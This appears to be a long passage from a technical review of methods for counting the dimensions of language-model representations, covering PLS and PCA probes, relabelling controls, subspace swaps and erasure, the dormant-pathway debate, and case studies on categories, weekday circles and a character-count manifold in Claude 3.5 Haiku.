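A PLS model for one numeric label is equivalent to a single vector of weights, however many components it has. Each reading *t*ₖ is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so the sum of all the *q*ₖ*t*ₖ is too. A probe with one direction could therefore replace the seven-component model for years of birth and have the same R² of 0.91. PLS found that direction in seven steps, one for each component.

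Lenartowicz and Plisiecki explain how many rounds PLS needs to reach the best linear predictor. Let Σ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates, and *c* the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the label. The best linear predictor has weights Σ⁻¹*c*. After *k* rounds, PLS can use any linear combination of *c*, Σ*c*, Σ²*c*, …, Σᵏ⁻¹*c*, so it reaches the best predictor once one of these combinations equals Σ⁻¹*c*.

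The number of PLS components needed for an exact answer equals the number of different variances among the activations' PCA components that covary with the label. If those PCA components all have the same variance, one PLS component is enough.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki give an example with two coordinates, each with variance 1, whose covariance is ½. The label is the first coordinate plus independent noise, so the single direction (1, 0) predicts it as well as possible. But the second coordinate also covaries with the label, because it covaries with the first, so *c* = (1, ½) and Σ*c* = (5/4, 1). PLS needs two components because these vectors are not parallel. The first component captures 89 per cent of what can be predicted, so an 80 per cent rule gives one component and a 95 per cent rule gives two.

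In real activations almost every PCA component has its own variance, and the exact number of components needed may run into the thousands. The practical count is where further gains become negligible, and it varies between datasets even when the signal is equally simple. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki planted the same kind of one-directional signal in random vectors with independent coordinates and in GloVe word vectors, an older type with one fixed vector per word. The one-standard-error rule most often selected two components for the random vectors and six for the word vectors. The extra components improved predictions on new words but did not correspond to extra dimensions in the signal.

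PLS can also find too few directions. In another simulation, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki built the label from two or three separate directions with different weights. In the strongest-signal condition, PLS found one direction that closely matched the planted ones, with an average cosine of 0.86 to 0.98, while the others had average cosines of at most 0.12. This is expected, because a weighted sum of directions is itself a direction, and a single numeric label contains no information about how to split it up.

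These experiments used word vectors, simulated data and infrared spectra, and none tested probes on a language model's internal activations. The algebra applies to any set of vectors, but how much it inflates the counts for years of birth or order of mention is still unknown. Two to six components is best read as an upper estimate of the number of dimensions the label requires.

### When a flat curve and a test disagree

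Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also predicted *valence*, how pleasant people find a word, from GloVe vectors for 13,365 English words. On held-out words, R² was 0.601 with two components, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four. Most people would call this curve flat after two components, and rules that favour small models select two.

A significance test gives a different result. It checks whether each new component correlates, on held-out words, with what the earlier ones leave unexplained. The test detected the third component with *p* around 10⁻²⁴ and the fourth with *p* around 10⁻¹¹. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove that false detections are rare for a stricter version of the test, which kept all five components they tried.

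The percentage rule and the test are consistent here, because with thousands of words a test can detect a gain of 0.006 quite reliably. The rule is used to judge whether a component is worth having, and the test to judge whether it has any effect at all. The size of the gain matters more when the claim is that a few components are enough. A curve that looks flat is weak evidence that the remaining components contain nothing about the variable. And by the argument above, a real third component does not imply that valence has a third dimension.

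A good fit also does not give the individual components a meaning. Rotating the three components within the space they span and then refitting the three slopes leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore support the subspace as a whole, and naming any single axis requires separate evidence. Even the whole subspace may not be specific to its label. Takagi and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, components fitted to the year people started work predicted their birth years better than components fitted to birth years did. This is a reason to check whether a subspace for one index also predicts text length, position or other quantities that tend to rise with that index.

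### How the coding of the labels changes the answer

For an index, the researcher can use a single number as the label or a separate yes-or-no label for each value. A predictor for a single number never needs more than one direction, so the researcher can find how many directions the class means span only by using the yes-or-no labels.

An index pair offers more options. In the stories by Dai and colleagues, three entities and four relations give twelve combinations.

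| Coding of the pair | Labels per example | Most directions the predictor can need |
|---|---|---|
| One number from 1 to 12 | 1 | 1 |
| One number for the entity, one for the relation | 2 | 2 |
| Yes or no for each entity and each relation | 7 | 5 |
| Yes or no for each combination | 12 | 11 |

Dai and colleagues labelled each of the twelve classes with two numbers, one for each index, and their curves levelled off at two to five components. With only two numbers to predict, the best linear predictor uses at most two directions, even if the twelve class means span eleven dimensions. Their result shows that both indices are easy to decode linearly, but ruling out a higher-dimensional arrangement would require fitting twelve yes-or-no labels, one per class.

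The numbers used as labels can also affect the apparent spacing. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) compared how models place numbers near successive powers of ten along one PCA component and along one PLS component fitted to the numbers themselves. In Llama 2 7B, each gap along the PCA component was about 0.83 times the one before, so the scale was even more compressed than a logarithmic one. Along the PLS component, each gap was about 2.6 times the one before, which is closer to the tenfold growth of the gaps in the labels. The order was similar in both cases, but PLS is a poor way to learn how a model spaces its values when the labels already supply a spacing.

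### Relabelling the values out of order

Shuffling labels across examples is a weak control for claims about order. It removes any link between activations and values, so a linear predictor will do better with the real labels whenever it can distinguish the values. A representation that gives seven boxes seven unrelated directions would pass this control as easily as one that places them on a line.

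A stronger control renumbers the values but gives all examples of a value the same number. All examples of the third box might get the label 1, those of the fourth box the label 2, and those of the sixth box the label 0. Boxes with unrelated directions, like the corners of the tetrahedron above, pass under any numbering, but boxes on a line fail under most.

The expected result has a simple formula. Suppose the class means span *d* dimensions, each value has equally many examples, and a linear predictor can recover the class means without noise. Averaged over all possible numberings of *K* values, R² is then exactly

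*d* / (*K* − 1)

If a representation of *K* values uses *d* dimensions, a predictor fitted to random numberings of those values has an average R² of *d*/(*K* − 1). A random numbering is equally likely to point in any of the *K* − 1 directions in which the values can differ, and the predictor can match only the part that lies in the *d* directions the representation uses. For seven boxes, the average is 0.17 for a line, 0.33 for a flat circle and 1 for seven unrelated directions. Noise lowers all of these, so a measured average should be compared with the R² for the true order.

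The control has less power when there are few values. Three entities on a line can be numbered in only three ways, counting reversals as the same, and the two wrong numberings still give an R² of 0.25.

Dai and colleagues relabeled their indices, but only with rising sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 1, 5, 30, 100. PLS predicted these almost as well as the original numbers, which they interpret as evidence that the activations preserve order. But PLS could also fit these labels if the representation had four unrelated directions. If the representation were evenly spaced points on a line, the R² for 1, 3, 9, 27 could reach only 0.84. Labels that were out of order would have distinguished between these possibilities much more clearly.

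AlQuabeh and colleagues showed how readily PLS can find an order that the researcher has supplied. They gave models random strings of letters and assigned each letter an arbitrary value, so that every string stood for a number in base 26. The models had no access to these values, but in Llama 2 7B the best PLS component still ranked the strings well, with a rank correlation of 0.88 and an R² of 0.45. Longer strings generally stood for larger numbers, and the model could easily represent a string's length.

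### A worked example with three different counts

Suppose a text lists seven boxes and each activation has five coordinates. Let *i* be the box's index, which runs from 0 to 6 and has a variance of 4. The first coordinate is *i* + *n* and the second is *n*, where *n* is an unrelated quantity with variance 1.5, such as a measure of sentence length. The other three coordinates are unrelated quantities with variances of 20, 12 and 9. All the unrelated quantities, including *n*, have an average of zero and are independent of one another and of *i*.

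Everything except *i* averages out, so the mean for box *i* is (*i*, 0, 0, 0, 0). The seven class means therefore lie on a line, and their span dimension is 1. With unlimited data, PCA and PLS give the following results.

| Components | Variance covered by PCA | R² from PCA | R² from PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 67% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 85% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

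The first three PCA components are the three large unrelated coordinates, which contain no information about the index. The fourth component mixes the first two coordinates in the proportions 3 to 1 and has variance 6. The fifth mixes them in the proportions 1 to −3 and has variance 1. Predicting the index exactly requires both the fourth and fifth components, so the PCA count is 5. A researcher who kept just enough components to explain 95 per cent of the variance would keep four. The discarded fifth component has only 2 per cent of the variance but accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in the index.

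PLS needs two components. Only the first coordinate covaries with the index, so *w*₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The best prediction from it is 8/11 of the first coordinate (apart from a constant), and *n* adds enough noise to limit R² to 0.73. Deflation subtracts 3/11 of the first coordinate from the second. The remainder covaries with the error of the first prediction, and PLS uses it as the second component. The two together give

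8/11 · *x*₁ − (*x*₂ − 3/11 · *x*₁) = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *i*

The final probe has the single direction (1, −1, 0, 0, 0). This is not the direction in which the class means differ, because the probe uses the second coordinate to cancel *n*, and that coordinate has the same average for every box. The two steps PLS takes also agree with the rule about variances, since the index covaries with two PCA components, whose variances are 6 and 1.

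Using seven yes-or-no labels would not change the PLS count in this case, although the best predictor for all seven together uses only one direction. Renumbering the boxes from 0 to 6 as 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 0, 6 does reveal the line, because no linear predictor can then achieve an R² above zero, with any number of components.

Finally, suppose the model did not represent *n* separately, so the second coordinate was always zero. PLS would then peak with one component instead of two. The representation would look simpler, but the peak would be 0.73 instead of 1 because PLS could not use the second coordinate to cancel the noise.

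## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

In the last example, *x*₁ − *x*₂ gives a box's index without error, but this doesn't show that later layers use the difference. They might compute it, use only *x*₁ with its noise, or ignore both coordinates. Linear probes predict parts of speech most accurately from BERT's earlier layers. But *LEACE* reports that deleting this information from one layer at a time did little harm to BERT's predictions before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

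### Three edits and a control

The simplest intervention moves the activation within the subspace, as when we added *u* to Box Z's activation. A *swap* is activation patching restricted to the subspace. If a base text and a source text give the activations *b* and *s*, then

*b* becomes *b* + *P*(*s* − *b*)

Here *P* projects onto the subspace, so everything at right angles to it stays the same. Finally, *removal* sets the coordinates in the subspace to their average. If the model depends on these coordinates, it should lose the ability to answer questions about the variable but still complete other texts.

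*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining such tests. The evidence is strong if copying an activation restores a behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples. Even then, an edit may create an activation that never occurs in normal use.

A large enough edit disturbs almost any answer, so researchers repeat the edit in random subspaces of the same dimension. The random edits also have to be as large as the original. A random five-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only 5/4,096 of the squared distance between two activations with 4,096 coordinates. A swap in that subspace moves the activation by about 3.5 per cent of the distance between the two, which is probably too little to change the answer.

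Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared edits of the same size on Gemma 2 2B, which puts code-block markers around its output when asked for JSON. Adding one direction, the difference between the output weights of the two possible first tokens, removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions did so, nor did any of ten directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens. The unrelated pairs are probably the stricter comparison, because meaningful directions tend to affect the output more than random ones. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that the output was 90 per cent more sensitive to movement along differences between class means than along random directions.

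### Sufficiency, completeness and the rank of an erasure

A subspace is *sufficient* if editing the activation within it changes the answer as intended. It is *complete* if removing it from the activation leaves no information about the variable. Neither property implies the other. Suppose two coordinates both hold a box's index and later layers read only the first. The first coordinate is sufficient but not complete, because a probe can still decode the index from the second. If later layers read neither coordinate, the plane they span is complete but not sufficient, because editing within it doesn't change the answer.

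*LEACE* showed that linear probes fail if and only if the class means coincide. An edit that multiplies every activation by a matrix *A* and adds a constant changes the class means in the same way, so *A* must map every difference between them to zero. The minimum number of dimensions the edit must remove to be complete for linear probes is therefore the number that these differences span, which is at most *K* − 1 for *K* classes.

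Of the many edits that meet this condition, LEACE changes the activations least. In the five-coordinate example, it subtracts the index *i* from the first coordinate (apart from a constant), which leaves only *n* in the first two coordinates. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), instead leaves *i*/2 + *n* in both coordinates, so a new probe can still reach an R² of 0.40.

*LEACE* also tested whether language models depend on information about parts of speech, by erasing it from the input to every layer. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of equal rank left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than guessing from word frequencies. Both methods remove all linear information about parts of speech, so the extra error presumably comes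 from other information that the older method removes.

"No linear probe" is also a narrower claim than it seems, because a linear score can rank examples better than chance even when the class means are equal (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). For example, suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a random member of the second class scores higher than a random member of the first 75 per cent of the time.

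### Learning which subspace to swap

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a subspace that passes the swap test. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, picks one of its intermediate variables, and chooses a number of dimensions *k*. The search rotates the base and source activations, replaces *k* of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and compares the model's answer with the one the algorithm gives when the variable has the source's value. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the two answers closer, without changing the model's weights. The usual score is *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

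The researcher chooses *k*, so the search doesn't measure a dimension directly. Researchers can repeat the search with different values of *k*, or learn the size of the subspace along with the rotation, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) does. Either way, the result can be too high or too low.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. With 16 units per layer, interchange accuracy for the two equality relations was 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00 for subspaces of 1, 2 and 8 dimensions. Each relation has only two values, so its class means differ along one dimension, but a researcher who required perfect accuracy would report eight.

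A large subspace may also contain something other than the intended variable. In BERT, a 256-dimensional subspace gave perfect accuracy for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search within that subspace found separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.98. The subspace apparently held the two words, which determine the relation, and need not have represented the relation itself.

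The search can manipulate even an untrained network if the hidden layer is large enough. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks and found that accuracy was no better than chance in small ones, but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-coordinate input. Allowing nonlinear transformations instead of only rotations makes this problem much worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that unrestricted transformations can match any network to any algorithm.

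The count can be too low if the training examples include only two values, because one direction is enough to swap any two class means. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) ran the search on activations from correct and incorrect answers, with 1 to 32 dimensions. In Mistral 7B, the score was 0.924 with one dimension, 0.927 with three and 0.906 with 32. With two classes, we'd expect a flat curve from one dimension onwards. The swaps also had to flip the output of a separate classifier, not the language model's answer, so they don't test whether the model uses the subspace. The paper still takes the peaks at one to five dimensions as causal support for its PLS count of two to eight.

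### The dormant-pathway objection

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap can produce the intended answer through a pathway that is normally inactive in the model. Its example is a network that copies a number *x*. The three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

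In this example, the base is 1, the source is 5, and the swap is along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the disconnected and dormant units. The two hidden activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and projecting this difference onto the direction gives (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the base's activation, (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the source's answer, even though the swap didn't change the unit that normally carries the number.

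Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Their texts introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The next word should be "Mary", and the model finds it partly by tracking which name came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this order in the hidden units of a feed-forward network and another in the activation after the same layer. The table shows how much of the model's average lead for the correct name each swap removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that the wrong name was ahead on average.

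| What the swap replaces | Inside the feed-forward network | Activation after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction inside the feed-forward network had a large effect, although swapping the whole activation there had no effect of the intended kind. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot reach the output. The direction in the activation after the layer passed the same check. Subspaces of 100 dimensions behaved much like single directions, and the search found an even stronger direction in a feed-forward network with random weights. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the activations between layers and confirming the result by other means.

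Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can reject a correct answer. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, the direction (0, 0, 1). This direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

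The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. Treating the mixed direction the same way gives 2.6 without rescaling but 5 again with it, because what remains of both directions points along (0, 2, 1). So the check can't be used to distinguish the working unit from the dormant pathway in this network.

The case for an illusion therefore rests on GPT-2, where the two groups largely agree on the measurements. The direction inside the feed-forward network flipped only about 4 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues think a shift of 46.7 per cent matters, because several parts of a model often contribute to the same behaviour. Wu and colleagues' search in the activation after the layer reached 70 per cent. They also criticise a second experiment, on stored facts, for training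 and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activation into parts that share as little information as possible, instead of searching for the largest effect. The paper's reason is that a dormant pathway requires two parts that share a lot of information.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of swaps along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation, so a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the copying network, swaps along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) change the output by 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the correct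 change of 4.

Let *g* be the direction in which the answer changes fastest, and θ the angle between *g* and the difference between the two activations. The largest effect of any single direction, relative to swapping the whole activation, is then

(1 + cos θ) / (2 cos θ)

This ratio is 3 when cos θ = 0.2. A search that rewards ever larger effects will tend towards this maximum. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, swapping along the direction DAS found just before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as swapping the whole activation. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of the whole swap removed most of the excess. An exaggerated effect along one direction can also make up for directions the search missed, so the reported dimension may be too small. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so it can serve as a reference. Even the direction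 that passed Makelov and colleagues' check has a larger effect than this reference, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole swap.

### Directions that predict and directions that control

The best direction for reading a variable is not always the best one for changing it. In the five-coordinate example, the probe computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ to cancel the noise *n*. To raise the index by one without changing *n*, we have to add 1 to *x*₁ only. But moving along the probe's direction until its output rises by one adds ½ to *x*₁ and subtracts ½ from *x*₂, which also changes *n*.

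Moving along the difference between the class means can also fail in real models. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding the difference between the class means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A direction built from the output weights of words such as "cannot" controlled refusals more effectively, and it lay about 83° from one of the directions that detect invented names. That angle is weak evidence that the two directions do different things, because two directions that both detected invented names were also about 83° apart.

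Shafran and Geva express the effect of a small edit as the product of three factors. *Capacity* is how strongly the output responds to movement in the edit's direction, *responsiveness* is how much the context allows the concept's words to gain probability, and *alignment* is whether the edit favours those words over others. In experiments on four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could reverse it.

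All three depend on the context. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the output was most sensitive to edits at the last token, but a direction for "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Editing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect. The output's sensitivity in a given context was also concentrated in few directions, with a median participation ratio of 23 to 47 depending on the model. (This covers every kind of change in the output, so it is not the dimension of any one variable.)

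Shafran and Geva then restricted linear probes to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept. The median steering score improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The unrestricted probes had evidently relied in part on directions that the models hardly respond to. A count of the dimensions needed for prediction can therefore include directions that an edit would not need.

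## Categories, cycles and counts

Kind of animal, day of the week and number of characters in a line of text are variables that models learn from general text. They have from 4 to 150 values, so the *K* − 1 ceiling runs from 3 to 149, a range wide enough to show whether the number of dimensions rises with the ceiling.

### Unordered categories

Park and colleagues' account of categories concerns the model's last step, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. Every token *y* has a fixed output vector *g*(*y*), and its score is the dot product of *g*(*y*) and the activation. Adding a vector *v* to the activation therefore changes the score of *y* by *v*·*g*(*y*).

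Park and colleagues require that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely and change nothing else, including which animal the model would name. The scores of "dog" and "tiger" must then rise by the same amount, or the odds between them would shift. The same goes for "flower" and "car". With a suitable choice of origin, this gives

*v*_animal · *g*(*y*) = *b* if *y* is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

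with *b* greater than zero. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} has one such vector for each value, and the shape with these vectors as its corners is a *polytope*. It is a *simplex* if it has the full *K* − 1 dimensions, like a triangle with three corners or a tetrahedron with four. Park and colleagues prove that the vectors form a simplex if, whatever probabilities one chooses for the values, some activation produces them.

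For values that exclude one another, the equation alone determines how many dimensions their vectors span. The average output vector of all fish words has a product of *b* with the fish vector and 0 with the mammal, bird and reptile vectors, so no combination of those three can equal the fish vector. The same holds for each of the others. The four vectors are therefore independent, and their differences span three dimensions. Because this count follows from Park and colleagues' requirements for a category vector, an experiment can only test whether such vectors exist.

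For that test, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Gemma 2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. In a poster on the same work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, they compare the projections of held-out category words with those of random words, and conclude that the vectors exist. The first version of the paper, from June 2024, described simple categories as simplices. The published version describes them only as polytopes. This is a weaker claim about dimension, because a polytope with four corners can be a flat square.

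A more serious problem is that simplices also appear where there are no meaningful categories. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the method to five lists of about a hundred unrelated words each and found simplices. A longer post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of shape in a matrix of random, untrained output vectors. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, and random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The method also starts by rescaling the vectors to vary equally in all directions, which brings them even closer to right angles.

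One of the paper's authors replied under the first post that the early experiments lacked baselines and that a new version had added them. The new controls support a different claim, that the vector for a broad category is at right angles to the step from it to a narrower one, such as from animal to mammal. When the two categories were estimated from separate words, this held for the real vectors but not for shuffled ones. The reply includes no comparable control for simplices, and any four lists of words would be expected to span three dimensions, as the four kinds of animal do.

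The sizes of the components could be more informative. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied small trees of words, such as one containing organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. In Gemma 2B's output vectors, the first component was roughly constant, the second separated plants from animals, and the third and fourth made the finer splits. However, components can have a clear order without a few of them dominating. In the model that Nava and Wyart fitted to this tree, the similarity of two words falls by a factor of 3.4 with each step between them. For flower, tree, bird and fish, that implies a participation ratio of 2.98 out of a possible 3.

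All these results concern fixed vectors, one per word, while an activation also depends on the surrounding text. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about such things as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The largest component of the resulting shifts in activations accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of their variance. Context evidently does more than move all words along one shared direction, so a simplex among output vectors may look different among activations in the middle layers.

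### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, wanted to distinguish a real two-dimensional feature, such as a circle, from two one-dimensional ones that a researcher happens to plot together. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in one of two ways:

- The two parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
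- The feature is a mixture of separate cases, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. An example is a code that gives each breed of dog its own direction.

A feature that splits in neither way is *irreducible*. A continuous two-dimensional circle is irreducible, but the three-dimensional simplex for four kinds of animal is not. Seven exact points on a circle are a borderline case. A line through two neighbours contains two-sevenths of the points, so they would count as a mixture under a strict reading of the formula. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each condition.

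They looked for candidates with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. The days and months lay around circles in calendar order, usually in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity and set the radius of the circle, so the full three-dimensional shape was closer to a cone.

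The order is unlikely to be an accident, because seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, counting reversals as the same, and twelve points in almost 20 million. The order also doesn't depend on which components are plotted. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the shortest closed path through the seven class means in the full activation space of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL followed the calendar every time.

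Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

For the intervention, the researchers fitted a linear probe from the first five PCA components of the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They then replaced the probe's output with the point for another day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so two dimensions are enough to specify the starting day.

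The probe's fit is weaker evidence for a circle, because the labels already form one. Five dimensions can fit seven values in a scrambled order with an average R² of 0.83, by the formula *d*/(*K* − 1). The circular edit also usually worked better than swapping all five components, but the comparison is unfair because the swap left any other trace of the original day in place.

The plane that the autoencoder found without task labels gives a stronger result. After edits in that plane at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer scored an average of 2.01 higher than the old one, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the task. When Engels and colleagues applied both planes to layer 6, the lead was still 2.32 with the autoencoder's plane but almost zero with the fitted one.

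None of this shows that the model adds two days by moving around the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht et al. in which Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The plane may supply the starting day to a calculation that happens elsewhere.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle is a continuous scale, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between the two days. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested clock times in Llama 3.1 8B and found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The plane of the circle contained 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours.

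They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit outside the plane, along the direction from early to late, changed it by one to two hours.

When a prompt said that a flight leaves sometimes on one day and sometimes on another, the activation stayed close to the angle of one of the two days rather than falling in the gap between them, and its radius shrank by 21 to 27 per cent. Both dimensions of the plane therefore carry information, with the angle giving the day and the radius giving something like the model's confidence in it.

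When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the response in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. Part of this pattern comes from the output scores for the day names, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded those names. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. If this is right, it is misleading to call the circle a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it still takes up two linear dimensions.

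### Counting characters in a line

A count of characters can take many more values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, so it has to add up their lengths and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and computed the mean activation at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150.

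A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but as with the tetrahedron, this does not mean that the counts lie on a line. PCA on the 150 means needed six of a possible 149 components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The means trace a curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and has a more complex twist in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but occupies about six linear dimensions.

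The model uses this subspace. Removing it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the mean for 42 and added the mean for another count, keeping only the part of the change within the six components. This changed whether the model broke the line.

One dimension would be too few. Spacing 150 counts far enough apart on a line would make the largest activations far larger than the smallest, and the model's normalization steps would then squeeze the distant counts together. A line also makes comparison difficult, because an attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them, and the product of two numbers on a line grows as either number grows. With a curve, the head can rotate the character counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger line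 width. The product then peaks just before the end of the line of text.

The bends come from fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions. Suppose the values stand around a closed loop, and each should resemble its near neighbours and be at right angles to all the rest. With 150 values, this takes roughly 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five keeps a constant and the two slowest waves around the loop, which are cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. If all five have equal weight, two points separated by an angle Δ have a similarity of

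(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

This falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises back to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rebound in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The means for counts that are fairly far apart point in partly opposite directions, and the means for counts that are even farther apart are similar again. The twisted ring discussed earlier is built from the same kind of waves.

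Comparing six dimensions with a maximum of 149 may still overstate how compact the representation is. Probes for the character count had a typical error of five characters, so the model does not clearly distinguish all 150 values. If it distinguishes only blocks of about ten characters, there are 15 distinct positions, and a fairer maximum would be 14 dimensions.

The model also tracks how many characters remain in the line of text. The researchers considered counts below 40, and two components held 92 per cent of the variance. Each attention head's output lay almost on a straight line, but these lines pointed in different directions, and the sum of the outputs formed a curve in a plane.

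Two projects followed up this work. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small model to break lines and found that the curve appeared at about the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the subspace before then had no effect. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that some dictionary features in open models each respond most strongly to a particular range of positions.

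### Steering with a vector, a subspace or a curve

*MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of locating a many-valued concept in activations, using four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method yields a direction, a subspace or a curve. The researchers draw random points from it, blend each point into the activation while the model answers an unrelated request, and have another language model judge the results. The score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the answers mention the concept, cover many of its values, remain fluent and still follow the request.

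In Gemma 3 1B, the two single-vector methods scored 1.04 and 0.68 on average, while five methods based on *affine subspaces* scored 1.54 to 1.59. An affine subspace is a subspace shifted away from the origin, here to the average activation for the concept. Most of the advantage came from the shift, since points scattered in all directions around that average, with no subspace, scored 1.39. However, this baseline did much worse in the other three models.

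For the affine methods, scores changed surprisingly little between 1 and 16 dimensions. This is poor evidence that countries or animals need only one dimension, because the test measures how varied the answers are, not whether steering can produce a particular one. Steering from any country to Peru could take many more dimensions than producing a variety of countries.

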